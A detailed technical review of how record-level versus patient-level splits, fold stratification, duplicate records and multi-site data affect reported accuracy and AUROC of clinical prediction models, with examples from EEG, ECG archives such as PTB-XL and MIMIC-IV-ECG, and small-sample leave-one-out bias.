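The hop-trial results are accuracies. *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction*, a preprint from May 2026, measures the effect on AUROC for patients who each have many measurements but only one yes-or-no outcome. Its clinical example uses daily oxygenation measurements from 101 infants with extremely low birth weight to predict retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease. The model was ridge logistic regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting.

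Splitting the infants' records at random inflated the AUROC by 0.078 for severe retinopathy (15 infants) and by 0.031 for retinopathy of any severity (48 infants).

The simulation generated 500 artificial datasets for each of 162 combinations of conditions, and 76,389 of these datasets were usable. Its benchmark was cross-validation that leaves out one patient at a time.

| Condition | Range simulated | Optimism grows with |
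|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 20 to 150 | fewer patients |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.1 to 0.5 | higher correlation |
| Autocorrelation within a patient | 0.2 to 0.8 | higher correlation |
| Share of patients with the outcome | 10% to 35% | rarer outcomes |

Intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between patients. At 0.5, half the variation comes from these differences. Autocorrelation is the resemblance between measurements taken close together in time, such as an infant's readings on Monday and Tuesday. Both make a randomly chosen test record more like the training data than a new patient's record would be, and Yuval and Rosset identify this mismatch as the source of the error. A rare outcome probably adds to the problem because the AUROC then depends on few cases. With 15 cases, each one appears in a fifteenth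 of the pairs of a case and a non-case that the AUROC compares.

The AUROC was too high under every combination, by 0.039 to 0.204. Since all four trends ran in the same direction, the smallest inflation should have occurred under the most favourable conditions, with 150 patients and weak correlations. Even that inflation is as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new models. Splitting by patient into ten folds agreed with the benchmark to within 0.002 on average, so researchers can use this faster method with almost no loss of accuracy.

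Datasets from a single hospital can be close to the unfavourable end of the simulated range. *Validation of Clinical Prediction Models with Repeated-Measures Predictors* (2026), a review by the simulation's author, gives the example of a hospital that admits 60 extremely preterm infants a year. About 9% of such infants develop necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, so five years of records would contain only 25 to 30 cases. The 9% rate is slightly below the lowest rate in the simulation.

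A 2021 study suggests that two recordings per person are enough to inflate accuracy. *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, by Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, used two ten-second voice recordings from each participant in the mPower study of Parkinson's disease, with patients and healthy people matched by age and gender. A support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible margin, had an accuracy of about 73.5% when the researchers split the data by record and 62% to 63% when they split it by person. On people they had set aside from the start, its accuracy was about ten points lower than with the split by person. Splitting by person therefore did not remove all the inflation, perhaps because the researchers also tuned the model's settings.

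### EEG recordings cut into segments

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds, because neural networks need many training examples. A five-minute recording yields 150 two-second segments, all from one person and usually all with the same diagnosis.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested what happens when such segments are split at random between training and test data. They trained a neural network from an earlier study, with its design unchanged, to tell 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the segments were split at random, but 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%) when each person's segments were kept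 in the same set. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was this low even though the patients with dementia were ten years older on average, a difference that could have helped the network separate the groups. The result comes from one network that the researchers did not tune, so a better model might still be able to detect Alzheimer's disease from EEG.

Their second experiment had a smaller gap, with accuracy falling from 79.1% to 65.1%. The task was to decide whether a 1.5-second segment came from an epileptic seizure, using recordings from 14 patients and equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data. As in the activity data of Saeb and colleagues, each person had records of every label, so a random split gave the network a smaller advantage, although pieces of one seizure could end up in both the training and test sets.

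*Medformer* (2024) introduced a neural network for medical time series and tested it on ADFTD, an EEG dataset of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 97.50% when the data were split by segment and 50.65% when they were split by person. The paper acknowledges that a segment-level split has little relevance to diagnosis in practice, but uses it as a quick check on whether a dataset contains features shared by people with the same disease. It concludes from the high score that the dataset contains learnable features of Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't follow, because a network could, like the voice models of Chaibub Neto and colleagues, score this highly by recognising people without learning anything about dementia.

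*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) repeated the comparison on two other disorders and reported both accuracy and AUROC. One dataset had 121 children, 61 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the other had 149 adults, 100 with Parkinson's disease. The model was a random forest with the same settings throughout.

| Dataset | Measure | Split by segment | Split by person |
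|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| ADHD | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's disease | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Parkinson's disease | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.675 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and calculating it involves no class balancing. It matters in the Parkinson's data because two thirds of the people are patients, so calling everybody a patient would give an ordinary accuracy of 67%. With a split by person, ordinary accuracy was 68% and balanced accuracy was 56.2%.

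Each of Aggul's segments shared half its signal with the next, so a random split put parts of the same second of EEG in both training and test data. This overlap probably made the leak worse, but the gap can be large without it, as it was in the Alzheimer's experiment of Brookshire and colleagues.

Cutting recordings into more segments also does little to make the results more certain. The ADHD dataset had 15,014 segments but only 121 children, so the uncertainty was still large. When Aggul split the data by person and resampled whole children to measure that uncertainty, one of the better neural networks had an AUROC of 0.749 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.652 to 0.834.

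Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 papers, all published since 2018, that applied deep learning to EEG diagnosis or seizure detection. Only 17 clearly kept each person's segments on the same side of the split. They counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described dividing recordings into segments but did not mention keeping people separate, so some of the others may have split correctly without saying so.

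Practice has changed only partly since then. *TS-P²CL* (2025) reports an accuracy of 98.36% and an AUROC of 0.999 on dementia EEG with a segment-level split, and also reports person-level results on five datasets. *Revitalizing Medical Time Series with Vision-Informed Retrieval* (2026) uses the person-level split to compare methods because clinicians diagnose people rather than segments.

### Duplicated people in brain-connectivity data

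Sharing people between training and test data does not always have such a large effect. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, used brain scans to predict three traits in children and young people. The features measured how closely activity in pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. They measured performance by the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

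To imitate a dataset that contains some people twice, the researchers copied 20% of the participants before splitting. In a dataset of 424 to 605 people, depending on the trait, this had very different effects:

- For age, *r* was 0.80 without leakage and rose by 0.04.
- For matrix reasoning, a test of solving visual puzzles, *r* was 0.30 and rose by 0.14.
- For attention problems, *r* was 0.01 and rose by 0.28.

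Age is strongly reflected in the scans, so the model could predict it well without the copies. The scans held almost no usable information about attention problems, so nearly all of the model's apparent success in predicting them came from leakage. Leakage therefore inflates performance most when a model predicts worst without it, which makes a useless model hard to tell from a moderately good one.

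These figures do not carry over directly to repeated scans. A copy is identical to the original, while a second scan of the same person would differ somewhat. On the other hand, most participants in this experiment had no copy, whereas everybody in the hop and EEG studies had several records.

Family resemblance between participants had much less effect. Putting members of one family on both sides of the split raised *r* by at most 0.02 in the full datasets, where most participants had no relatives in the data, and by only 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample made up entirely of twins. The choice of model mattered more. Across the datasets, copying 20% of participants raised *r* by up to 0.45 for support vector regression, but by no more than 0.17 for a simpler method designed for brain-connectivity data.

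The effect of leakage varied widely in small samples. In subsamples of 100 people from the largest dataset, ignoring family ties when predicting matrix reasoning changed *r* by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. A single small study could therefore show no inflation, or even a drop in performance, by chance.

Rosenblatt and colleagues found a still larger effect from a different mistake: selecting features using the training and test data together raised *r* for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. The hop-trial study by Karbalaie and colleagues may have a mild form of the same problem, because they chose 10 of 624 features before cross-validation, using a ranking from pooled data. They argue that fixing the features in advance kept the test folds from influencing the choice. But if the ranking used data from people who were later test cases, even the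 accuracy of 0.66 is somewhat too high.

Splitting data by person also doesn't show how well a model will perform at another hospital. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a competition to diagnose autism from brain scans, in which entrants could not see the test data. The best entries had an AUROC of about 0.80 on the hidden test data but 0.72 on scans from a site added afterwards.

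### Comparing the gaps

A ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy is not equivalent to a 0.10 drop in AUROC, because accuracy also depends on the cut-off and often on prevalence. With two equally common classes, however, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5, so a perfect score is 50 percentage points or 0.5 higher. The 47-point gap in the Alzheimer's experiment is nearly that large.

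Differences between studies are hard to attribute to one cause because the studies vary in patients, sensors and models at once. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. In the hop trials, all ten classifiers used the same people and features, which isolates the effect of the model. The simulation isolates the effects of the number of patients and the correlations within patients. The evidence that gaps are smaller when each person has both labels is weaker, because the two experiments by Brookshire and colleagues also used different recordings and networks.

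The table groups the results by measure and includes two studies from the 2017 dispute and its aftermath.

| Study | Records split | Measure | By record | By person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggul | EEG segments, 121 children, ADHD | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.663 | 0.33 |
| Aggul | EEG segments, 149 adults, Parkinson's | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.675 | 0.32 |
| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Voice recordings, 32 people, Parkinson's | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.20 |
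| *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation* | Daily measurements, 101 infants, severe retinopathy | AUROC | – | – | 0.08 |
| *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation* | Simulated measurements, 20 to 150 patients | AUROC | – | – | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Brookshire and colleagues | EEG segments, 98 people, Alzheimer's | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% | 47 points |
| Brookshire and colleagues | EEG segments, 14 people, seizures | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% | 14 points |
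| Karbalaie and colleagues | Hop trials, 72 people, extra trees | Accuracy | 91% | 66% | 25 points |
| Karbalaie and colleagues | Hop trials, 72 people, logistic regression | Accuracy | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Tougui and colleagues | Voice recordings, two per person, Parkinson's | Accuracy | 73.5% | 62.3% | 11 points |
| Saeb and colleagues | Movement records, 30 people, activities | Accuracy | about 98% | about 93% | 5 points |
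| Aggul | EEG segments, 121 children, ADHD | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% | 35 points |
| Aggul | EEG segments, 149 adults, Parkinson's | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% | 36 points |
| *Medformer* | EEG segments, dementia | F1 | 97.5% | 50.7% | 47 points |
| Rosenblatt and colleagues | Brain scans, 20% of people copied | Correlation *r* | – | – | 0.04 to 0.28 |

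## Folds matched on diagnosis, age and sex: PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG

Large public archives often come with ready-made folds, as do two widely used ECG archives, PTB-XL from Germany and MIMIC-IV-ECG from the United States. Both keep all of a patient's ECGs in the same fold, which removes the main cause of inflated results in the hop and EEG studies. Within PTB-XL, and within one of the two sets of folds for MIMIC-IV-ECG, the folds also have a similar mix of diagnoses, ages and sexes. Such folds still depend on correct patient identifiers, and a patient with many ECGs can still dominate the test data. A good result on them also does not show how well a model would work at another hospital.

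### How PTB-XL assigns patients to folds

*PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 ten-second ECGs recorded from 18,885 patients between 1989 and 1996. Each ECG has one or more labels from a list of 71 standard statements, such as "normal ECG" or "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm. Most patients have one ECG, but 2,127 have between two and ten, for a total of 5,079 ECGs, or 23% of the dataset. Splitting by ECG rather than by patient would therefore put many patients in both the training and the test data.

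Stratifying on one yes-or-no diagnosis is simple, because cases and non-cases can be dealt out separately. With 71 statements there are far too many combinations to deal out each one. Wagner and colleagues therefore adapted a method that Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas published in 2011, which works through the labels one at a time. Their version has five steps:

1. For each patient, pool the statements from all of their ECGs, their sex and their 20-year age band into one list. A label that applies to two of the patient's ECGs counts twice.
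2. Among the patients who do not yet have a fold, find the label with the fewest ECGs.
3. Take the patients with that label one by one, and put all of a patient's ECGs in the fold that is furthest below its fair share of the label.
4. If several folds tie, choose the one that most needs ECGs of any kind.
5. Return to step 2 until every patient has a fold.

A patient can enter fold 9 or 10 only if a human is known to have checked the labels of all their ECGs. The archive's publishers intend folds 1 to 8 for training, fold 9 for validation (adjusting the model's settings) and fold 10 for the final test.

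The invented example below has eight patients, nine ECGs and three folds. Fold 3 is the test fold, so it contains only patients with checked labels. All eight patients are in one age band to keep the example short, since age bands work the same way as sex.

| Patient | ECGs | Sex | Labels certainly checked | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, atrial fibrillation | woman | no | 1 |
| B | 1, atrial fibrillation | woman | yes | 2 |
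| C | 1, atrial fibrillation | man | yes | 3 |
| D | 1, normal | woman | yes | 3 |
| E | 1, normal | woman | yes | 1 |
| F | 2, both normal | man | yes | 2 |
| G | 1, normal | man | no | 1 |
| H | 1, normal | man | yes | 3 |

Atrial fibrillation is the rarest label, with three ECGs, so each fold should get one. Patient A cannot go into fold 3, and folds 1 and 2 are tied on every criterion, so patient A goes into one of them at random, here fold 1. Patient B goes into fold 2, chosen at random from folds 2 and 3, which leaves fold 3 for patient C.

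The rarest label among the remaining patients is "woman", with two ECGs. Folds 1 and 2 already have a woman and fold 3 has none, so patient D goes to fold 3. All three folds now have one woman, but fold 3 has two ECGs and the others have one each. Patient E therefore goes to fold 1 or 2, and the draw gives fold 1.

Only men with normal ECGs are left. Each fold should get two normal ECGs and fold 2 has none, so both of patient F's ECGs go there. Folds 1 and 3 each need one more. Patient G cannot go in fold 3, so he goes in fold 1, and patient H goes in fold 3. Every fold ends up with one ECG that shows atrial fibrillation and two normal ones. Fold 1 has two women and the others have one each.

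Starting with the rarest label matters because each patient placed in a fold also counts toward that fold's share of the patient's other labels. If the procedure started with common labels, such as normal ECG or male sex, it might place most patients with a rare condition before reaching that condition, and could then no longer spread them evenly.

PTB-XL's actual folds show the benefit of stratification. The dataset's rarest statement about the shape of the ECG, a kind of premature heartbeat, applies to only ten ECGs. If these came from ten patients and the folds were random, the test fold would have a 35% chance of containing none. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate ECG models, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) found one such ECG in the test fold, exactly its proportional share. But stratification cannot add cases, and one is too few for a useful result, since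 the AUROC is then the share of non-cases that score below that single ECG.

### Why the folds match

Wagner and colleagues stratified the folds to reduce the bias and variance that uneven folds can add to performance estimates such as a cross-validated AUROC. They also wanted the test fold to resemble the training data as closely as possible, so that differences between training and test patients would not affect a model's score. They published the fold numbers so that research groups could compare their models on the same test fold.

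Matching the folds on age preserves the age difference between sick and healthy patients. If people with a heart condition are on average ten years older than the rest of the archive, they will be about ten years older in every fold. A model can therefore still score higher by recognising age, and only an AUROC calculated within age groups would remove that advantage.

### Cleaner labels in the validation and test folds

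Wagner and colleagues could not always reconstruct who had checked a label, but they were certain of a human check for 73.7% of the ECGs. The other 26.3% are all in folds 1 to 8, where they make up about a third of the data. Many of their labels may still be correct. Wagner and colleagues call their estimate very conservative because a large part of the archive went through a second check that left no exact record. Another cardiologist reviewed a random sample from the proposed test set and confirmed its labels.

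How cleaner test labels affect the AUROC depends on the kind of error they remove. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that a mislabelled patient scores like any other patient with the same true condition. Let *a* be the share of supposed cases who are really non-cases, and *b* the share of supposed non-cases who are really cases. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

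If the true AUROC is 0.90, *a* is 10% and *b* is 2%, the measured AUROC is 0.85. Correcting these errors would raise the reported figure by 0.05 without changing the model. The higher figure would not be optimistic, because 0.90 is how well the model really ranks the patients.

Other errors can make the AUROC too high. All uncertain labels in PTB-XL began as automatic reports from ECG machines. A model trained on such reports may learn a machine's systematic mistakes, which would be scored as correct if the test labels came from the same machine. Human checks in the test fold reduce this risk but may not remove it, because an existing report can sway the cardiologist who reviews it.

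For at least one rare condition, the uncertain labels do not seem to be much worse than the others. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, made new folds from PTB-XL and a Chinese archive and trained models to find signs of an extra electrical pathway in the heart. Of the 57 PTB-XL cases in the training and model-selection folds, 44 lacked a certain human check, but the models did not miss these more often than the rest. The numbers are small, and the result concerns missed cases rather than labels in general.

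The restriction on folds 9 and 10 also affects which patients they contain. A patient with ten ECGs qualifies only if a human is known to have checked all ten, so patients with many ECGs are probably rarer in these folds. Automatic reports became more common towards the end of the recording period, so later ECGs are probably rarer too. Wagner and colleagues found that the distribution of labels and sexes in the two folds was very close to that of the whole archive, but the procedure does not match folds on recording date or number of ECGs per patient.

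Researchers still use the folds as intended. *RAG-TRACE* (November 2026), a study of AI-generated ECG reports, used folds 1 to 8 for training, fold 9 to calibrate the predicted probabilities and fold 10 for testing.

### The same ECG under two identifiers

A patient-level split works only if each patient has one identifier. Version 1.0.2 of PTB-XL, released in 2022, dropped 36 ECGs because their raw data were identical to those of other ECGs in the archive (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022, release notes to *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*). The change log for that version, included in the files of PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3*, gives the fold of both ECGs in each pair.

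| Where the two copies lay | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same fold | 19 |
| Two different training folds | 9 |
| A training fold and validation fold 9 | 4 |
| A training fold and test fold 10 | 3 |
| Validation fold 9 and test fold 10 | 1 |

The procedure puts all of a patient's ECGs in one fold, so the copies in the 17 pairs split across folds must have had different patient identifiers. In three of those pairs, a model could be trained on one copy and tested on the other in the final test. The publishers preferred to delete the copy in fold 9 or 10 so that researchers could still fairly test a model trained on an earlier version, because the test no longer included a copy of an ECG from its training data.

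Version 1.0.3 removed two more duplicates, which leaves 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients.

Three shared ECGs can hardly change the AUROC of a common diagnosis. About 547 of the roughly 2,180 ECGs in the test fold show a past or present heart attack. If all three shared ECGs were among those 547, and the leak moved each from outscoring half of the non-cases to outscoring all of them, the AUROC would rise by 3/547 × 0.5, or less than 0.003. But for a label with only three cases in the test fold, the same change in a single shared case could raise the AUROC by about 0.17.

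The duplicates also allow a rare check on the labels, because the annotators had treated the two copies as separate ECGs. In 16 of the 36 pairs, the copies had different labels. One tracing was labelled "normal" in one copy and as having T-wave abnormalities in the other. Eight pairs had both copies in the human-checked folds (9 and 10), and three of those pairs had different labels. Version 1.0.3 replaced the conflicting labels with a consensus.

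A search for identical data finds only copies of the same recording. If a hospital registered a patient twice and recorded a new ECG each time, the two ECGs would differ and could still be in different folds.

Some archives, including Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo, the Chinese archive that Altman used, have no patient identifiers. Altman therefore took all 142 ECGs that showed signs of the extra pathway, from both archives, and compared their heartbeat shapes. The condition gives a patient's heartbeat a stable and distinctive shape, so two ECGs from one person should look nearly the same. No pair was similar enough to count as a near-duplicate. This makes leakage among the cases unlikely, but Altman notes that ECGs taken years apart might differ enough for the check to miss them. The check also left out the non-cases, which are far more numerous.

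### Random and stratified folds in MIMIC-IV-ECG

MIMIC-IV-ECG is much larger than PTB-XL, with about 800,000 ECGs from 161,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* (Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp, 2024) linked these ECGs to patients' discharge diagnoses from the hospital or emergency department. These labels come from the patient's whole stay and include conditions such as diabetes, whereas PTB-XL's labels describe what an expert or a machine read from the tracing.

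The dataset has 20 folds, with 18 for training, one for validation and one for testing. It comes with two assignments of patients to folds, one random and one that uses multi-label stratification to match the folds on diagnoses, sex, age band and whether the patient was an outpatient. Both are meant to keep each patient in one fold.

Random folds are less likely to split rare diagnoses unevenly in the MIMIC-IV-ECG benchmark than in PTB-XL, because even the rarest of its 1,076 diagnostic codes applies to about 2,000 ECGs. If each of these came from a different patient, a random fold would receive about 100 of them on average, and usually between 80 and 120. The counts vary more in practice because some patients have several ECGs with the same diagnosis.

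Version 1.0.1 of the dataset corrected unspecified problems in the stratified folds. Results from before and after the correction may not be comparable, so researchers who use those folds need to state the version. The correction does not affect the original benchmark, which used the random folds.

### One ECG per stay or per patient

Keeping all of a patient's ECGs in one fold prevents leakage, but a patient with many ECGs can still count more in the test. *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool* (Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp, 2024) presents the original benchmark, which used 184,700 ECGs from 83,738 emergency patients, with 4,204 patients in the test fold. The median patient had one ECG, but one patient had 171. Training used all the ECGs in the training folds, while validation and testing used only the first ECG of each stay, so that patients with many ECGs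 would not bias the evaluation.

An invented example shows how large that bias can be. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a certain diagnosis. Of these, 99 have one ECG each, which the model scores above 80% of the non-cases on average. The hundredth patient has 171 ECGs from 12 stays. The last two columns give the AUROC if the model detects this patient's condition easily, scoring each of the 171 ECGs above 99% of non-cases, or badly, scoring each above only 30%.

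| ECGs in the test | From the hundredth patient | Share of all case ECGs | AUROC, recognised easily | AUROC, recognised badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 63% | 0.920 | 0.483 |
| First of each stay | 12 | 11% | 0.821 | 0.746 |
| First of each patient | 1 | 1% | 0.802 | 0.795 |

When the test set includes every ECG, a single patient's recordings can make the same model look excellent or worse than chance. Testing only the first ECG from each stay removes most of this effect, but a patient with 12 stays still counts 12 times.

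The first ECG is also the most relevant one for the intended use. Strodthoff and colleagues had in mind a tool to help doctors decide which emergency patients need attention first, when only the first ECG is available. Staff probably record later ECGs more often in patients they already know to be ill. Testing on every ECG could be appropriate for a monitor that checks each new tracing and raises an alarm when needed, provided the report made clear how few patients the ECGs might come from.

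*ECG-LabWAS* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) went further and scored only each patient's earliest record for each task. The model used a single-lead ECG to detect abnormal laboratory results, such as low potassium, and the team's own test group had 11,229 samples from 3,187 emergency patients. For the 33 abnormalities that the model detected best in two hospital systems, mean AUROC was 0.692 with one record per patient and 0.686 with all samples.

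Repeated records therefore lowered the average AUROC only slightly in this study. The comparison slightly favours using one record per patient, because Liu and colleagues had chosen the 33 abnormalities partly for their high AUROC in that setup. The average can also hide larger changes for individual abnormalities, especially rare ones.

### Leaving out a whole source

PTB-XL's ECGs come from 51 recording sites and 11 types of device, but the fold assignment procedure does not use either. Training and test data are therefore both likely to include patients from the larger sites. To measure how well a model works at a new hospital, researchers can instead use leave-source-out cross-validation, which holds out all the data from one source at a time.

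Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared the two approaches on 103,438 ECGs from five sources. Three sources were Chinese, one was American, and one combined PTB-XL with an older, smaller German archive. They trained four kinds of model to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm, and measured performance by macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each label.

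In one experiment they trained on a single source and estimated performance by five-fold cross-validation within it, using the same 2011 stratification method that Wagner and colleagues had adapted. They then trained a model on the whole source and tested it on each of the other four. For the German source, the cross-validated macro-AUROC was on average 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the macro-AUROC on the other sources, depending on the model. The cross-validated estimate was too high in 19 of the 20 combinations of source and model, by as much as 0.13.

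In another experiment, they set aside one source as the "new hospital" and built the model on the other four. They estimated its performance with four-fold cross-validation, which mixed the four sources in every fold, and with leave-source-out cross-validation, which made each source its own fold. They then tested the final model on the fifth source, and repeated the process with each source as the new hospital. The table shows the average error of each estimate, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

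| Model | Error, mixed folds | Error, leave-source-out | Gap between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.118 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | under +0.001 | 0.046 |

Leave-source-out estimates were nearly right on average, but they could be far off for a particular hospital. For the residual network, the estimate for a single new source was typically off by 0.137, not much better than the 0.159 for mixed folds. With only five sources, each estimate depends heavily on which hospitals are in the dataset.

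Repeated patients might explain part of the gap. Four of the five sources lacked patient identifiers in the version that Leinonen and colleagues used, so the same person could be in several of the mixed folds. For the largest source, Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo, Leinonen and colleagues list 45,152 patients and Berger and colleagues list 10,646, for the same number of ECGs. But in the one source with identifiers, from a hospital in Shandong, 96% of patients had a single ECG. Cross-validation scores within that source were still too high by 0.07 to 0.08, so repeated patients cannot be the main explanation there.

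### Why matched folds miss the drop

Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and the way their staff label ECGs. When every fold contains the same mixture of all three, testing on a held-out fold does not show how a model performs when any of them changes. Adding folds or matching them more closely does not help, because stratification removes the differences between folds that such a test would need.

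When researchers pool several hospitals and mix them across folds, a model can also raise its score by recognising the hospital, much as it can by recognising the patient under a record-level split. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an ECG from the tracing and the patient's age and sex. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. Altman found that a model could tell PTB-XL from the Chinese archive with an AUROC of 0.949, using only ECGs without signs of the extra pathway. Filtering both datasets' signals in the same way lowered the AUROC only to about 0.90.

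Atrial flutter, a fast heart rhythm, shows how much recognizing an ECG's source can raise a model's AUROC. In the data of Leinonen and colleagues, 8,060 of the 8,473 ECGs with this label came from Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo, which supplied only 38% of the ECGs without it. A model that ignores heart rhythm and scores every ECG from that source 1 and every other ECG 0 would have an AUROC of 0.79 for atrial flutter in the pooled data. Within any single hospital, all of its scores would be equal and its AUROC would be 0.5. Leave-source-out cross-validation would reveal this problem because each test fold contains a single source.

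The labels may be part of the problem. Altman points out that this archive has more than four times as many ECGs with atrial flutter as with atrial fibrillation, a ratio that no real group of patients would produce. A model that recognises atrial flutter could score badly there because the archive uses the label differently.

AUROC can rise when a model is tested on data from a new source. Strodthoff and colleagues tested their emergency-department model on six heart conditions in CODE, an external ECG dataset, and AUROC rose for all six, including from 0.908 to 0.970 for atrial fibrillation. They think the external task was easier because the model had to separate only a few broad conditions instead of many similar ones. An external result therefore reflects the new patients and labels as well as how well the model generalizes to a new hospital.

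Leinonen and colleagues still recommend mixed folds when several hospitals build a model together and only those hospitals will use it, which agrees with the principle of targeted validation. They also warn that leave-source-out estimates can be too low when there are only two or three sources, because removing one takes away much of the variety in the training data.

### Folds for comparing models

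Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, presented the first benchmark results for PTB-XL and complained that the field lacked well-defined procedures for comparing algorithms. A test fold that resembles the training data is an advantage for such comparisons, though the publishers of PTB-XL did not design its folds to predict performance at a new hospital. If every model is tested on the same patients, differences in their scores cannot come from differences in the patients. If every model's score fell by 0.05 at another hospital, the best model on fold 10 would still be the best there.

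This defence is sound up to a point, but small numbers of cases weaken it. In PTB-XL's standard test fold, 13 labels have fewer than ten cases. Wagner and colleagues recommend the macro-AUROC so that common diagnoses do not dominate the result, but it gives a label with three cases as much weight as one with hundreds. Of the 28 papers on ECG models that Berger and colleagues surveyed, 23 reported results on PTB-XL, and 12 of the 28 gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

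Berger and colleagues showed the effect on a task with 19 labels for the shape of the ECG. They compared pretrained models, then repeated the comparison without the four labels that had fewer than ten test cases.

| Model | Macro-AUROC, all 19 labels | Macro-AUROC, 15 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |

MERL fell from first to third. On one of the dropped labels, which had three cases, its AUROC was 0.92 and KED's was 0.59. That difference alone adds 0.017 to MERL's average relative to KED's, more than MERL's lead of 0.002. The confidence intervals of the three models overlap in both columns, so neither ranking is reliable.

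Heavy use of one test fold can also favour models that score well by chance. According to the archive's page, 1,593 publications cite the dataset. If many groups try many models on the same 2,180 or so ECGs and publish the ones that do best, part of each published model's lead may be due to chance, even though no patient is in both the training and test data.

Leinonen and colleagues also found that some models lose more performance than others at a new hospital. Cross-validation with mixed folds from four sources overestimated macro-AUROC at the fifth source by 0.112 for the residual network and 0.040 for the transformer, so a lead of less than 0.07 for the residual network could disappear there. When they trained on one source at a time, however, the residual network had the highest AUROC both in cross-validation and at the other hospitals.

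## Small datasets: how uneven folds push AUROC below chance

In a small dataset, uneven folds can push a model's AUROC below 0.5, the value for random scores, whereas the splits in the earlier sections mostly made models look better than they were. Holding out cases for testing leaves a smaller share of cases in the training data, so the model tends to predict lower risks for the held-out cases. For the same reason, it tends to predict higher risks for held-out non-cases. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, called this stratification bias, while Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call it distributional bias. Stratified folds in a large archive such as PTB-XL have nearly equal shares of any common diagnosis, but in a study of 30 or 50 patients a single record can change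 the result.

### Holding out one record

Leave-one-out cross-validation is popular for small datasets because each model trains on all the records but one. Suppose there are *N* records and a share *m* of them are cases, which makes *Nm* cases. If the held-out record is a case, one case is missing from the training data. If it is a non-case, all the cases are still there. The share of cases in the training data is therefore

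- (*Nm* − 1)/(*N* − 1) when the held-out record is a case;
- *Nm*/(*N* − 1) when it is a non-case.

The share is always higher for a non-case, by 1/(*N* − 1).

With ten records, five of them cases, the two shares are 4/9 and 5/9. A model could ignore the patient's measurements and predict only the share of cases in its training data.

| Held-out record | Cases in training data | Prediction | Negative of the prediction |
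|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5 cases | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Each of the 5 non-cases | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | −0.56 |

Every case scores lower than every non-case, so all 25 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0. A model that predicts the negative of the share gets all 25 right and has an AUROC of 1. Both models are useless, because either would give all new patients the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A larger dataset doesn't change either result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With 10,001 records, the predictions differ by only 0.0001, but the AUROCs are still 0 and 1.

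Accuracy can fall below chance in the same way. In the example, a model that always predicts the more common class in its training data would be wrong about all ten records.

### Pooled and averaged AUROC

AUROC compares cases with non-cases, so it cannot be calculated for a fold with a single record. Researchers who use leave-one-out therefore rank the scores from all the folds together, which gives a pooled AUROC. With larger folds, they can also calculate an AUROC for each fold and take the mean, which gives an averaged AUROC.

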